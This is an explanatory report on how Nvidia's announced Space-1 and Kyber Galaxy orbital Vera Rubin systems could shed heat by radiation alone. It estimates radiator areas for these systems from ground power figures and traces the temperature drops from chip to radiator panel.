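# Cooling Nvidia's Space-1 Vera Rubin Hardware in Orbit by Radiation Alone

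## What has Nvidia announced for orbit, and which problems did it leave open?

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of them, that carries data-center computers and runs them on sunlight. It could analyse pictures from other satellites without first sending them to the ground, or take on computing work from Earth. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced hardware for such satellites twice in 2026. In March it presented the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, and in December it announced Kyber Galaxy, a much larger system it is designing with the rocket company SpaceX. Both use Nvidia's Rubin chips, which turn a lot of electricity into heat. On the ground, that heat ends up in the surrounding air or water. A satellite has neither around it, so in practice the only way it can keep losing heat for years is by giving off infrared light.

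### The Space-1 module

Nvidia introduced Space-1 on March 16, 2026, at GTC, its developer conference in San Jose. In the press release, Nvidia (2026) described a module for spacecraft with tight limits on size, weight and power. The module connects a Rubin GPU (a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI arithmetic) to a CPU, a general-purpose processor. Nvidia wants satellites to use it to run large language models on board, and named orbital data centers, satellite image analysis and autonomous spacecraft as uses.

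The release's only performance figure for the module is that its GPU delivers up to 25 times the AI compute of an H100, the data-center GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022, for inference (running a finished AI model rather than training one) in space. Nvidia did not explain the 25, but it may come from comparing peak speeds in two different number formats. According to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026), Nvidia projects up to 3.6 exaflops (3.6 billion billion operations a second) for a satellite with 72 Rubin GPUs, or 50 petaflops per GPU. That figure assumes NVFP4, a number format that uses only four bits for each value. An H100 peaks at about 2 petaflops in an eight-bit format, and 50 divided by 2 is 25. If Nvidia made that comparison, some of the gain comes from less precise arithmetic, and all of it is peak speed. Nvidia gave no wattage with the figure,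 so a thermal engineer cannot use it.

Space-1 was not on sale when Nvidia announced it, but was "to be available at a later date". Two smaller Nvidia computers for satellites, Jetson Orin and IGX Thor, were on sale that day. The release named Starcloud, Sophia Space, Planet, Kepler Communications, Axiom Space and Aetherflux only as users of Nvidia's "accelerated computing platforms", which could mean anything from a Jetson board to a server on the ground. Some press reports misread this as saying that all six companies were already deploying Space-1. Five of the six supplied statements for the release, but only Baiju Bhatt, the head of Aetherflux, mentioned Space-1. The heads of Kepler and Sophia spoke of Jetson Orin. *Nvidia Launches Space-Ready AI Platforms for Orbital Data Centers* (Shein, 2026) also wrongly describes Thor and Orin as parts of the module, when they are separate products.

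### What Huang said about cooling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, spent about 43 seconds on Space-1 in a keynote that ran for more than two hours. In the transcript that Nvidia (2026) published, he calls data centers in space "obviously very complicated to do" and says that Nvidia is working on the new computer with partners. He lists ways of losing heat that don't work in space, including convection, which leaves "just radiation". He says Nvidia has to figure out how to cool the systems and has "lots of great engineers working on it", then moves on to another product.

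Published versions of Huang's wording differ. In Nvidia's transcript, his list begins with "no connection", evidently a transcriber's error for "no conduction". Payload's *nvidia announces new hardware to unlock orbital data centers* and SiliconANGLE (2026) both quote him as saying "no conduction", the only reading that makes physical sense. Shein's version omits the phrase.

Huang promised that the computer would go to space but gave no date and no cooling design. He did not say whether the problem was the radiators' size, their weight or the chips' operating temperature. SiliconANGLE described the cooling mechanism as a work in progress. ITdaily's *Nvidia wants to launch Vera Rubin into space* went further, saying that the problem was unsolved and that the hardware could hardly be called ready for space until Nvidia had a solution. Huang's words fit SiliconANGLE's description better, because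 spacecraft have always shed their heat by radiation and he cannot have meant that nobody knows how to do it. But ITdaily was right that Nvidia had announced a computer for orbit without showing how to cool it.

Huang had been blunter about money on an earnings call in February, when, Shein reports, he said of orbital data centers that "the economics are poor today, but it is going to improve over time". Cooling adds to the cost because, as PC Perspective's *GTC In Spaaaaace! The Space-1 Vera Rubin Module* (2026) pointed out, radiators have weight and every kilogram of payload makes the launch more expensive. The article also remarked on how few details Nvidia had given.

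### How heat moves inside a spacecraft and out of it

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat. Current flows through the chip's transistors and wires, and their resistance warms them. The signals that carry the results out take a negligible amount of energy with them. A computer that draws one kilowatt therefore produces about one kilowatt of heat, which the cooling system has to remove as fast as the chips produce it. If it falls behind, the chips get hotter until they slow down to use less power (throttling) or shut off.

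Heat has three ways to travel. Conduction is the flow of heat through a material from its hot side to its cold side, as atoms and electrons pass energy to their neighbours. The power it carries is

*P* = *k* × *A* × Δ*T* / *L*

where *k* is the conductivity of the material, *A* the cross-section of the path, Δ*T* the temperature difference between its ends and *L* its length. Convection is the transport of heat by a moving liquid or gas, such as the air that a fan blows over a hot surface or the water that a pump drives past it. For a surface of area *A* that is hotter than the fluid by Δ*T*,

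*P* = *h* × *A* × Δ*T*

where *h* depends on the fluid and on how fast it flows. Radiation is the electromagnetic waves that every object gives off because it is warm. At the temperatures of a computer these waves are infrared. They need no material to travel through, and their power grows steeply as the object gets hotter.

A data center on Earth moves its heat outdoors by conduction and convection. In orbit, there is almost no matter outside the hull to carry heat away by either process. The cold of space does not make computers there easy to cool, because space is also an insulator, as PC Perspective noted. Thermos flasks have a vacuum between their walls because it insulates. A spacecraft can also shed heat by evaporating water, as spacesuits do, but this uses up the water, so it works for a spacewalk but not for a computer that has to run for years.

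Huang's "no conduction" is true of this last step, from the spacecraft into space. Inside the hull, conduction and pumped liquid still move most of the heat. A piece of copper with a cross-section of one square centimetre and a thickness of two millimetres conducts about 100 watts when one face is five degrees hotter than the other. A one-metre copper bar with the same cross-section conducts only about two watts, even with a fifty-degree difference between its ends. Because conduction works well over millimetres but carries so little heat over metres, it is used to move heat from the chip into a cold plate, a metal plate with channels through which coolant flows. The coolant then carries the heat to a radiator.

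Nvidia already builds its Rubin servers this way for use on the ground. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* explains that the company's earlier liquid-cooled servers used cold plates for the GPUs and CPUs and moving air for everything else. In a Rubin server, liquid cools every component. Nvidia made the change to fit more computing into a rack and to cut noise and overhead, but it also helps in orbit, since parts that depend on moving air would overheat in a vacuum. The remaining task is heat rejection, which means getting the heat off the spacecraft and into space, and ground servers offer no model for it.

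### From a module to a 72-GPU system

Nvidia's next announcement about orbit came on August 24, in a press release mostly about CPUs. SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business behind the Grok chatbot, was buying Nvidia's Vera processors for its data centers. Nvidia (2026) said SpaceXAI also planned to take the technology into orbit on Starmind, SpaceX's planned constellation of computing satellites. The first Starmind satellite, a design SpaceX calls AI1, would use an "optimized" version of the Vera Rubin NVL72. On the ground, the NVL72 is a full rack in which 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs work as one computer, and it needs far more cooling than a module with a single GPU.

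In that release, Nvidia listed thermal management, power, bandwidth, reliability and physical integration among the constraints that set orbit apart from a conventional data center. It offered no solution and no launch date. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, wrote on X the same day that the system would launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, "with significant scale in 2028". The Taiwanese site KOCPC quotes his post but then credits the date to Nvidia.

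Nvidia (2026) announced the system's name, Kyber Galaxy, on December 1 at a GTC conference in Washington. It described Kyber Galaxy as the orbital form of the NVL72, designed jointly with SpaceX, and said the work would lead to a reference architecture that other space companies could build from. Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, reported that the system would go into Starmind satellites and perhaps into other spacecraft. Boucher (2026), in *Nvidia unveils Kyber Galaxy rack for SpaceX orbital data centres*, gives 2027 for the first launches, but TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) points to Nvidia's standard caveat that it will offer features on a "when-and-if-available" basis.

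Kyber Galaxy has the same 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs as the ground rack, in new packaging. (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX’s 2027 Launch* (2026) incorrectly lists 32 CPUs.) Nvidia (2026) described the packaging in a technical post on the day of the announcement, and GeekRadar summarises the layout. The processors sit on 18 compute blades, which works out at four GPUs and two CPUs per blade. Nine more blades hold the switches for NVLink, the fast connection that lets the GPUs act together. All the blades connect through a midplane, a circuit board that replaces the ground rack's cabled spine. TechSpot adds that Nvidia has made the electronics tolerant of radiation, able to recover when a particle flips a bit, and has chosen materials that release little gas in a vacuum.

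Kyber Galaxy is easy to confuse with Kyber, Nvidia's ground rack for a later chip, Rubin Ultra. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, cited a report by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis that midplane problems had delayed the ground rack. Kyber Galaxy also has a midplane, but it carries the current Rubin chip, and the report concerns the ground rack. EconoTimes compares Kyber Galaxy's size with a Kyber rack's, but the right comparison is with the NVL72.

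Kyber Galaxy is about a third of the size and weight of the NVL72. Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice president in charge of data-center computing, told reporters at a briefing that it weighs about half a metric ton, comparable to the payload of a typical commercial satellite. GeekRadar treats the one-third figures as targets that Nvidia has yet to meet, while in TechSpot's account Buck spoke as if the engineers had met them.

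The half ton almost certainly excludes the radiators, the solar arrays and the rest of the satellite, although TechSpot found this unclear. GeekRadar reads the one-third targets as covering the compute package alone, and the arithmetic supports that reading. Three times half a ton is a ton and a half, roughly what a fully equipped AI rack weighs on the ground without its outdoor cooling plant. The equipment that gets rid of the heat would add to the half ton, and shrinking the compute package wouldn't make that equipment lighter, because 72 GPUs at a given power give off the same heat however tightly Nvidia packs them.

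The December announcement settled the general cooling method. Liquid loops will collect the heat, and deployable radiators, panels that travel folded and open in orbit, will give it off. This is an advance on March, when Huang had no design to show. In March, radiation was the reason that cooling would be hard, but by December Nvidia was presenting "abundant solar power and radiative cooling in space" as two attractions of orbit. Musk went further in the same release, saying that "the most economically compelling place to put compute will be space", provided that SpaceX achieves full reuse of its Starship rocket. Neither company gave cooling figures to explain why Nvidia now presented radiation as an advantage.

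### Who supplies the cooling, and what became of Space-1

Nvidia plans to leave the radiators to its partners. According to its product page for space computing, Nvidia provides the computing systems, while partners provide the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch operations. SpaceX is the partner for Kyber Galaxy. Other companies have their own plans. Sophia Space, for example, describes its platforms as "passively cooled".

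Nvidia's work and its partner's must meet somewhere in the liquid loop, because the cold plates sit on Nvidia's chips and the radiators are on the partner's satellite. Coolant that arrived too warm would make the chips throttle, however good the cold plates were. The partner can run the radiators hotter and make them smaller if the chips can tolerate warm coolant. The "we" in Huang's "we have to figure out" therefore covers at least two companies, and Nvidia has left the last and hardest step, radiating the heat into space, to its partner.

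The same page offers Kyber Galaxy in two classes, one with the performance of the NVL72 and one with that of an NVL4, which in Nvidia's naming means four GPUs. It does not mention Space-1. An earlier version of the page, Nvidia's *Space Computing*, listed the Space-1 module as one of four products, with the "up to 25x" claim. Neither version explains whether Nvidia renamed the module, absorbed it into the new line, postponed it or dropped it. The smaller class might be descended from Space-1, since a four-GPU system is closer to a "module" than a 72-GPU one, but that is a guess and does not establish that Kyber Galaxy replaced Space-1.

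### What Nvidia has not published

Anyone who wants to check whether the cooling can work needs a handful of figures, and Nvidia has released none of them for its orbital systems:

- The power draw of Space-1 or of Kyber Galaxy. It fixes the amount of heat, and TechSpot names its absence as the reason that outsiders cannot easily judge how large the radiators must be.
- The supply temperature, meaning the temperature of the coolant as it arrives at the chips, and how much the coolant warms up on its way through. Together they determine how hot the radiators can run.
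- The area of the radiators, their mass, and whether they radiate from one face or from both.
- The speed that the system can sustain. The 3.6 exaflops are a peak, and GeekRadar found no figure for continuous operation in Nvidia's design notes. A satellite with plenty of electricity may still have to throttle its chips if the radiators cannot keep up.

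## How large a radiator does a Vera Rubin system need?

At its maximum power, a ground NVL72 rack would need about 240 square metres of radiator panel at 45°C, nearly the area of a doubles tennis court, or about 200 square metres at 60°C. These areas count one face of each panel, though both faces radiate. They are ideal values calculated from Nvidia's published power figures for its ground hardware, and a real satellite would need more. Nvidia has not published the power of Space-1 or Kyber Galaxy, so any radiator size for those systems is an estimate from the ground versions.

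### Why cold space cools slowly

Space is cold in the sense that an object far from any star, with no heat source of its own, would eventually cool to about −270°C, because almost no radiation would reach it. But how fast an object radiates heat depends on its own temperature and surface, and at the temperatures of a computer the rate is low.

A painted surface at 45°C radiates about 520 watts per square metre. Water ten degrees cooler, pumped over the same surface, could carry off 50,000 watts per square metre, assuming a convection coefficient of 5,000 watts per square metre per degree, a moderate value for pumped water. The radiating surface would have to be almost a hundred times larger to remove the same amount of heat.

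A painted metal box one metre on each side radiates about 3 kW from its six faces at 45°C. If the box weighed half a ton, the weight Nvidia gives for Kyber Galaxy, and stored heat roughly as well as steel does, computers drawing 200 kW inside it would warm it by about 0.8°C every second. The hull of a computing satellite is therefore far too small to cool the computers, so the satellite has to unfold panels that add radiating area.

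### What a panel gives off

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

*P* = *ε* × *σ* × *A* × *T*⁴

Here *A* is the area of the surface and *σ* is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The temperature *T* is in kelvin, which starts at absolute zero, so 0°C is 273 K. The emissivity *ε* measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, which has an emissivity of 1. Polished metal is usually below 0.1, so it radiates poorly at any temperature, while ordinary white and black paints both reach about 0.9. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of the engineering and economics of computing satellites, gives radiators an emissivity of 0.8 to 0.95.

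The heat a panel radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a modest change in temperature has a large effect on output. Heating a panel from 45°C to 77°C raises its absolute temperature by only 10 percent, from 318 to 350 K, but raises its output by 46 percent.

A flat panel that stands clear of the satellite radiates from both faces, so each square metre of panel gives off 2*εσT*⁴. Some published estimates count the area of both faces and others count only one, so the same radiator can look twice as large. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) calculates 38 m² of radiating surface, or 19 m² of two-sided panel, for a Starlink V2 mini, one of SpaceX's communications satellites, assuming 40 kW of heat and a radiator at 370 K (97°C).

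Even 19 m² is too small for that much heat. The paper leaves out emissivity for simplicity, and a value of 0.9 would raise the area to 21 m². The 370 K comes from a post in which Musk said that GPUs are designed to operate at that temperature. A panel has to be cooler than the chips for heat to flow to it, so the real panel would have to be larger still. Yet the paper notes that the satellite's radiators look two to three times smaller in photographs than its estimate. It suggests that the solar cells may be less efficient than it assumed, or that batteries store part of the power during the day. If so, the satellite has less than 40 kW of heat to radiate, and the photographs do not contradict the law.

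### What a panel absorbs

A radiator in Earth orbit also takes in heat. It absorbs direct sunlight, sunlight that Earth reflects, and the infrared that Earth itself gives off. Subtracting these from the output leaves the net heat flux, the watts per square metre of panel that are available for cooling the computer. For a panel with an equal view of Earth from both faces, the heating terms in NASA's *Introduction to On-Orbit Thermal Environments* lead to

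*q* = 2*εσT*⁴ − *αS* sin *θ* − 2*FαρS* cos *ξ* − 2*FεE*

The term *αS* sin *θ* accounts for direct sunlight. It has no factor of 2 because the Sun can shine on only one face at a time. The solar absorptance *α* is the fraction of sunlight that the surface absorbs. *S* is the intensity of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,367 W/m² on average, and *θ* is the angle between the panel and the Sun's rays.

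A surface can absorb little sunlight and still radiate heat well, because sunlight and radiated heat are mostly at different wavelengths. According to NASA, more than 98 percent of the Sun's energy arrives at wavelengths below 4 micrometres, while an ideal emitter at 300 K (27°C) gives off more than 99 percent of its energy above 4 micrometres. White paint reflects most of the short wavelengths and emits the long ones. A transparent Teflon film with a silver backing does better. NASA's survey of thermal equipment for small satellites lists solar absorptances of 0.07 to 0.09 for such films when new, although coatings darken with age.

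A new silvered film facing the Sun would absorb about 110 W/m². A matte black panel would absorb about 1,300 W/m², which is more than its two faces radiate at 45°C, so it would heat the computer. Engineers avoid this by turning the radiator edge-on to the Sun, which makes the angle *θ* and the direct sunlight term zero. Small pointing errors add little heat. An error of five degrees lets about 120 W/m² of sunlight fall on the panel, but a surface with an absorptance of 0.1 absorbs only 12 W/m² of that.

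Reflected sunlight depends on where the satellite is. Earth reflects a fraction *ρ* of the sunlight that reaches it, about 0.3 on average, and *ξ* is the angle between the Sun and the vertical at the point on the ground below the satellite. At noon the Sun can be overhead there, which makes cos *ξ* equal to 1. In a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, the Sun is always near the horizon and cos *ξ* is close to zero, so NASA's simplified model gives no reflected heat. The true amount is a little higher because part of the Earth in view is in daylight. For a panel with an absorptance of 0.1, reflected sunlight would add about 20 W/m² over the noon side of Earth and less over the day-night line.

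*F* is the view factor, the share of the outlook from one face that Earth fills. Directions straight in front of the face count for more than directions near its edge. A face that points straight down from 600 km has a view factor of 0.84. For a vertical panel, one whose plane passes through the centre of Earth, each face has

*F* = (π − 2*φ* − sin 2*φ*) / 2π

where *φ*, in radians, is the angle by which the horizon lies below the horizontal. It follows from cos *φ* = *R* / (*R* + *h*), with *R* the radius of Earth and *h* the altitude. At 600 km the horizon lies 24 degrees down and *F* is 0.25. Both faces together then come to 0.50. A horizontal panel has Earth in view from its lower face only, but that face alone comes to 0.84, so a vertical panel takes in about 40 percent less of Earth's heat.

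A panel can be vertical and edge-on to the Sun at the same time. In a dawn-dusk orbit, a satellite that keeps the same side towards Earth can hold its panels close to this orientation throughout the orbit.

### Earth's infrared

Earth's infrared is the largest of the three heat loads for a panel in this position. Earth as a whole must radiate as much energy as it absorbs from the Sun. It absorbs 70 percent of the sunlight that reaches it and radiates from its whole surface, which has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. The infrared flux *E* is therefore 0.7 × 1,367 / 4, or 239 W/m².

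A coating that kept out Earth's infrared would also reduce the heat the radiator emits. Earth's infrared has much the same wavelengths as the radiator's own, and a surface absorbs as well as it emits at any given wavelength. The Earth term therefore contains the emissivity *ε* rather than the solar absorptance *α*. A vertical panel at 600 km with an emissivity of 0.9 absorbs 0.25 × 0.9 × 239, or about 54 W/m², on each face, for a total of roughly 110 W/m² over both faces.

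A higher orbit helps a little because less infrared from Earth reaches the radiator. NASA's *Earth Orbit Environmental Heating*, a Goddard Space Flight Center guideline, calculates a view factor of 0.19 for a vertical plate at 1,000 km and a flux of 46 W/m² per face before adjusting for emissivity, compared with 60 W/m² at 600 km.

The 239 W/m² is an average over the whole Earth. NASA's design tables for orbits that pass near the poles range from 97 to 350 W/m² when averaged over 16 seconds, but only from about 190 to 240 W/m² when averaged over a 90-minute orbit. Lightweight structures such as radiators respond to the short swings. At 350 W/m², the vertical panel would absorb about 50 W/m² more than usual, which would briefly cut its net output at 45°C by 5 percent.

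If the computer were off and the panel received only Earth's infrared, the panel would cool to about −93°C, where it emits as much heat as it absorbs. Engineers call this the sink temperature. Near Earth, it is a better measure of a radiator's surroundings than the −270°C of deep space.

### How the output rises with temperature

The second column below shows how much heat the two faces of a panel radiate at an emissivity of 0.9. The third shows what remains after subtracting the infrared absorbed from Earth, for a vertical panel at 600 km, edge-on to the Sun, neglecting reflected sunlight. The fourth shows the panel area needed to radiate away 100 kW.

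| Panel temperature | Ideal output, both faces | After Earth's infrared | Panel area for 100 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 750 W/m² | 650 W/m² | 155 m² |
| 45°C | 1,050 W/m² | 940 W/m² | 107 m² |
| 60°C | 1,260 W/m² | 1,150 W/m² | 87 m² |
| 80°C | 1,590 W/m² | 1,480 W/m² | 68 m² |

Running the panel at 55°C instead of 45°C reduces the required area by 13 percent. Other ten-degree increases save a similar amount, from 14 percent between 20 and 30°C to 12 percent between 70 and 80°C. Absorbed heat also offsets a smaller share of a hotter panel's output. Earth's infrared cancels 14 percent of the output at 20°C and 7 percent at 80°C.

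The computers limit how far a designer can take this, since Nvidia designs its ground racks for coolant that arrives at 45°C.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) instead proposes panels that carry solar cells on one face and radiate 370 W/m² from the other at 20 to 30°C. Each kilowatt of heat then needs 2.7 m² of panel, about two and a half times as much as with a two-sided panel at 45°C. But the satellite needs a large area for its solar cells anyway, and the same panels serve both purposes. Minimising radiator area makes most sense when the radiators are separate structures, as Kyber Galaxy's deployable ones would be.

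### How much power Rubin hardware draws on the ground

The radiator's size also depends on how much heat the system produces. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet for the Vera Rubin family lists memory, bandwidth and speed, but not power. In a note under the performance charts, Nvidia assumes 1,800 watts per Rubin GPU to project the speed of a four-GPU system. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives a final rating of 2,300 watts, up from an original 1,800. Both numbers may be valid for the same chip at different power settings.

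A Vera Rubin superchip joins two of these GPUs to one Vera CPU. The datasheet gives no power figure for the superchip either, but adding up the parts gives an estimate. Nvidia rates the Vera CPU at 250 to 450 watts, depending on how the customer configures it. With the CPU at 450 watts, the superchip comes to 4.05 kW with the lower GPU figure and 5.05 kW with the higher one. These totals leave out network chips and losses from voltage conversion.

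Nvidia lists a thermal design power of 227 kW for the full NVL72 rack at MaxP, the highest GPU power setting. Engineers plan the cooling and wiring for this level, though a rack in use may draw less. Rack builders give similar figures. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the liquid cooling for the same 227 kW, GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows for up to 240 kW, and 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* gives a range of roughly 190 to more than 230 kW.

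The two GPU ratings could explain that range. An extra 500 watts for each of 72 GPUs adds 36 kW, which is the difference between 191 and 227 kW. If so, the 227 kW rack has 2,300-watt GPUs, which together would draw 166 kW. The CPUs would draw up to 16 kW more, leaving about 45 kW for switches, network cards and losses. The radiator has to get rid of all this heat, so sizing it for the GPUs alone would make it about a quarter too small.

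A rack can also do useful work on less than half of its 227 kW maximum. Nvidia ran the DeepSeek-R1 language model on a Vera Rubin NVL72 and used software to limit the rack's power. This cut the power that an operator had to reserve for the rack from 136 to 101 kW without reducing throughput. The test covered only inference, though, and Nvidia expects racks that train models to draw more on average.

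### The panel area for each system

Dividing these powers by the net fluxes at 45°C and 60°C gives the following areas.

| Ground hardware | Power | Panel area at 45°C | Panel area at 60°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Rubin GPU | 1.8–2.3 kW | 1.9–2.5 m² | 1.6–2.0 m² |
| Vera Rubin superchip | 4.05–5.05 kW | 4.3–5.4 m² | 3.5–4.4 m² |
| NVL72 in Nvidia's inference test | 101 kW | 108 m² | 88 m² |
| NVL72 at maximum power | 227 kW | 242 m² | 197 m² |

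A single GPU needs a panel about the size of a door or a little larger, which many satellites could carry. If Space-1 ran its one GPU and one CPU at the same power as the ground hardware, it would need a radiator of 2.4 to 2.9 m² at 45°C. Nvidia may well run the chips more slowly in a module for small spacecraft, and the radiator area would shrink in proportion to the power.

Kyber Galaxy's power limit affects the radiator area more than the panel temperature does. Raising the temperature from 45°C to 60°C reduces the area by 18 percent, while lowering the power from the maximum to the level in the inference test reduces it by 56 percent. The 108 m² needed for the inference test is close to the 110 m² radiator that SpaceX plans for AI1. But Kyber Galaxy's chips may run at different settings from the ground rack's, so the similar areas do not establish that Kyber Galaxy will draw 101 kW.

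A satellite is also less able to absorb brief power peaks than a data center. Nvidia advises ground operators to size the cooling at each rack for MaxP but the building's water loop for MaxQ, a lower setting that gives the best performance per watt. This works because many racks share the loop and seldom peak together. A satellite with one 72-GPU system has no other racks to offset its peaks. Its coolant and metal can absorb a short burst of extra heat, but for longer periods the radiator has to reject heat at the system's full power, or software has to limit that power.

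A radiator this large is also heavy. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a radiator for 1.25 megawatts of heat would weigh 12.5 tons, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. At that rate, the radiator for a 227 kW rack would weigh about 2.3 tons, more than four times as much as Kyber Galaxy. The estimate assumes 5 kg per square metre of radiating surface. *Orbital Data Centers* gives a possible range of 2 to 10 kg, so the radiator could weigh less than half as much as estimated, or twice as much.

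### What the ideal figure leaves out

All of these areas are for a panel at a single temperature. In a real radiator, the coolant cools as it crosses the panel. If it enters at 60°C and leaves at 45°C, the panel radiates about as much as a uniform one at 53°C. The NVL72 at maximum power would then need about 220 m², rather than the 197 m² it would need if the whole panel were at 60°C. The metal between the coolant tubes is also cooler than the tubes, because heat has to flow sideways to reach it. If the surface is on average 5°C cooler than the coolant, a panel with coolant at 45°C needs 7 percent more area.

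Objects in a panel's view add to its heat load. When two parallel panels at the same temperature are close together, their inner faces radiate mostly into each other, and only their outer faces do much cooling. A designer therefore can't save space by stacking radiators and has to spread them out.

The solar arrays are harder to keep out of a radiator's view because they have to face the Sun while the radiators stay edge-on to it. This puts the two at right angles, so the warm back of an array can take up part of the view. If an array back at 60°C fills a tenth of the view from each face of a radiator, the radiator absorbs about 110 W/m² from it over both faces, as much as it absorbs from Earth.

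*Orbital Data Centers* allows for obstructions by multiplying the panel's output by a factor of 0.7 to 0.9. This in effect assumes that whatever blocks the panel's view sends back as much heat as it receives. At 45°C, a factor of 0.85 raises the area for a 227 kW rack from 242 to about 290 m².

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* sizes its 12.5-ton radiator with the same factor of 0.85 and assumes that each face absorbs 150 W/m², nearly three times what Earth's infrared alone adds to a vertical panel. At 350 K (77°C), this gives a net flux of about 500 W/m² per face, or 1,000 W/m² for a two-sided panel, compared with about 1,425 W/m² for the ideal panel at 600 km. The paper's allowance for absorbed heat may be too large for a radiator that stays edge-on to the Sun, but a satellite that sometimes has to turn its panels out of position would need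 some of it.

An early design can fall much further short. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a two-by-three-metre radiator that radiates about 2 kW while water cooling holds the electronics at about 80°C. An ideal two-sided panel of that size at 80°C would radiate nearly 9 kW. If both faces of the proposed panel had a clear view of space, it would radiate 2 kW at an average temperature of about −17°C, and the water in it would freeze. The design more likely radiates from one face or has considerable spare area. The comparison also shows why the temperature of the electronics is a poor guide to the temperature of the radiator.

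Pumps, power converters, radios and steering equipment also use electricity and give off heat. To account for them, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* adds 25 percent to the computers' power. If the satellite sheds this extra heat through the same radiator panels, they must be a quarter larger.

A radiator needs spare area because its coating will darken and a small piece of debris may puncture a tube and disable a section. How much to add depends on the orbit and how long the satellite must last.

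These corrections multiply. A 227 kW rack with coolant at 45°C needs 312 m² of radiator if the panel surface averages 40°C and obstructions reduce the view factor to 0.85. Adding 25 percent for the rest of the satellite's equipment brings the area to 390 m², and a 15 percent reserve brings it to about 450 m², almost twice the ideal figure. For a rack limited to 101 kW, the same corrections raise the required area from an ideal 108 m² to about 200 m².

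## How does the heat travel from a Rubin chip to the radiator?

Heat flows from a chip to a radiator only if each part along the way is cooler than the one before it. In a Rubin system at 1,800 watts per GPU, the transistors would be at about 86°C and the radiator's surface at about 45°C. This 41-degree drop means the radiator has to be larger, since a panel at the transistors' temperature would need only about 60 percent of the area. Engineers can shrink the radiator by reducing the temperature drop or by letting the chips run hotter, but both options have drawbacks.

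### One watt's route

The chip's transistors turn electricity into heat in a very thin layer on one face of the silicon. The heat crosses the rest of the silicon, less than a millimetre, and passes into the package's copper lid. Two solid surfaces pressed together touch at only a few points, and the gaps between them insulate, especially in a vacuum. Manufacturers therefore fill the gaps between the silicon and the lid with a thermal interface material, which can be solder, grease or liquid metal. A second layer of thermal interface material joins the lid to the cold plate, where the heat passes through the walls of narrow channels into the coolant.

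A pump moves the coolant to the radiator. There the heat enters the wall of a tube and spreads sideways into a fin, a thin sheet of metal attached to the tube. The fin's surface gives it off as infrared light. *Orbital Data Centers* writes the whole route as a sum:

*T*ⱼ = *T*(radiator) + Δ*T*(package) + Δ*T*(cold plate) + Δ*T*(loop) + Δ*T*(panel)

*T*ⱼ is the junction temperature (the temperature of the transistors), and each Δ*T* is the temperature drop across one stage. The next table gives plausible values for a Rubin GPU.

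| Place | Drop from the place before | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | – | 86°C |
| Back of the silicon | 7°C | 79°C |
| Top of the copper lid | 9°C | 70°C |
| Cold plate | 6°C | 64°C |
| Coolant, on average | 14°C | 50°C |
| Wall of the radiator tube | 1°C | 49°C |
| Fin surface, on average | 4°C | 45°C |

Only the coolant temperature is based on a figure from Nvidia. The temperature drops are assumed values for 1,800 watts leaving 16 square centimetres of silicon, and for aluminium fins one millimetre thick on tubes ten centimetres apart. The result agrees with *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, which estimates a junction temperature of 85 to 90°C for a Rubin GPU with coolant arriving at 45°C.

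Most of the temperature drop occurs within a few centimetres of the chip, where all the heat must pass through a small area, and it grows in proportion to the chip's power. At 2,300 watts, the higher of the two reported ratings, the difference between transistors and coolant would rise from 36 to 46 degrees. The transistors would average 96°C, unless Nvidia has improved the cold plate enough to compensate.

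Running a GPU at half power would halve the temperature difference between its transistors and the coolant, to 18 degrees. The coolant could then be 18 degrees warmer without making the transistors hotter. With half the heat to shed and a hotter surface, the radiator would need about 40 percent of its original area, but the satellite would have to carry more GPUs to do the same work.

### Nvidia's 45°C coolant

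Nvidia described the cooling of its Rubin servers in a blog post on June 21, 2026. The coolant is 75 percent water and 25 percent propylene glycol, an antifreeze, and circulates in a closed loop. It can enter the rack at up to 45°C and leaves at roughly 55°C. Nvidia reports that the processors run at full performance even with coolant this warm, because the cold plates keep them within the temperatures the company has validated.

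On the ground, warm coolant is useful because outdoor air can cool it. A data center that needs colder coolant has to run chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, whenever the weather is too warm. With coolant at 45°C, Nvidia expects dry coolers, which blow outdoor air through large radiator coils, to be enough for most of the year in many climates. It cites an industry estimate that raising the temperature in a chiller plant by one degree cuts cooling energy costs by about 4 percent, and says that a 50-megawatt site could save over $4 million a year in energy and water.

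Those savings stop growing once the coolant is comfortably warmer than the hottest outdoor air. In orbit there is no such limit, because each additional degree shrinks the radiator by about 1.3 percent. A system that gives off 150 kW, about two-thirds of the ground rack's maximum, needs an ideal panel of 160 m² with coolant arriving at 45°C. If the chips needed coolant at 20°C, the panel would need to be about 230 m². On the ground, an operator could cool the coolant by the same 25 degrees by running a chiller and paying for more electricity.

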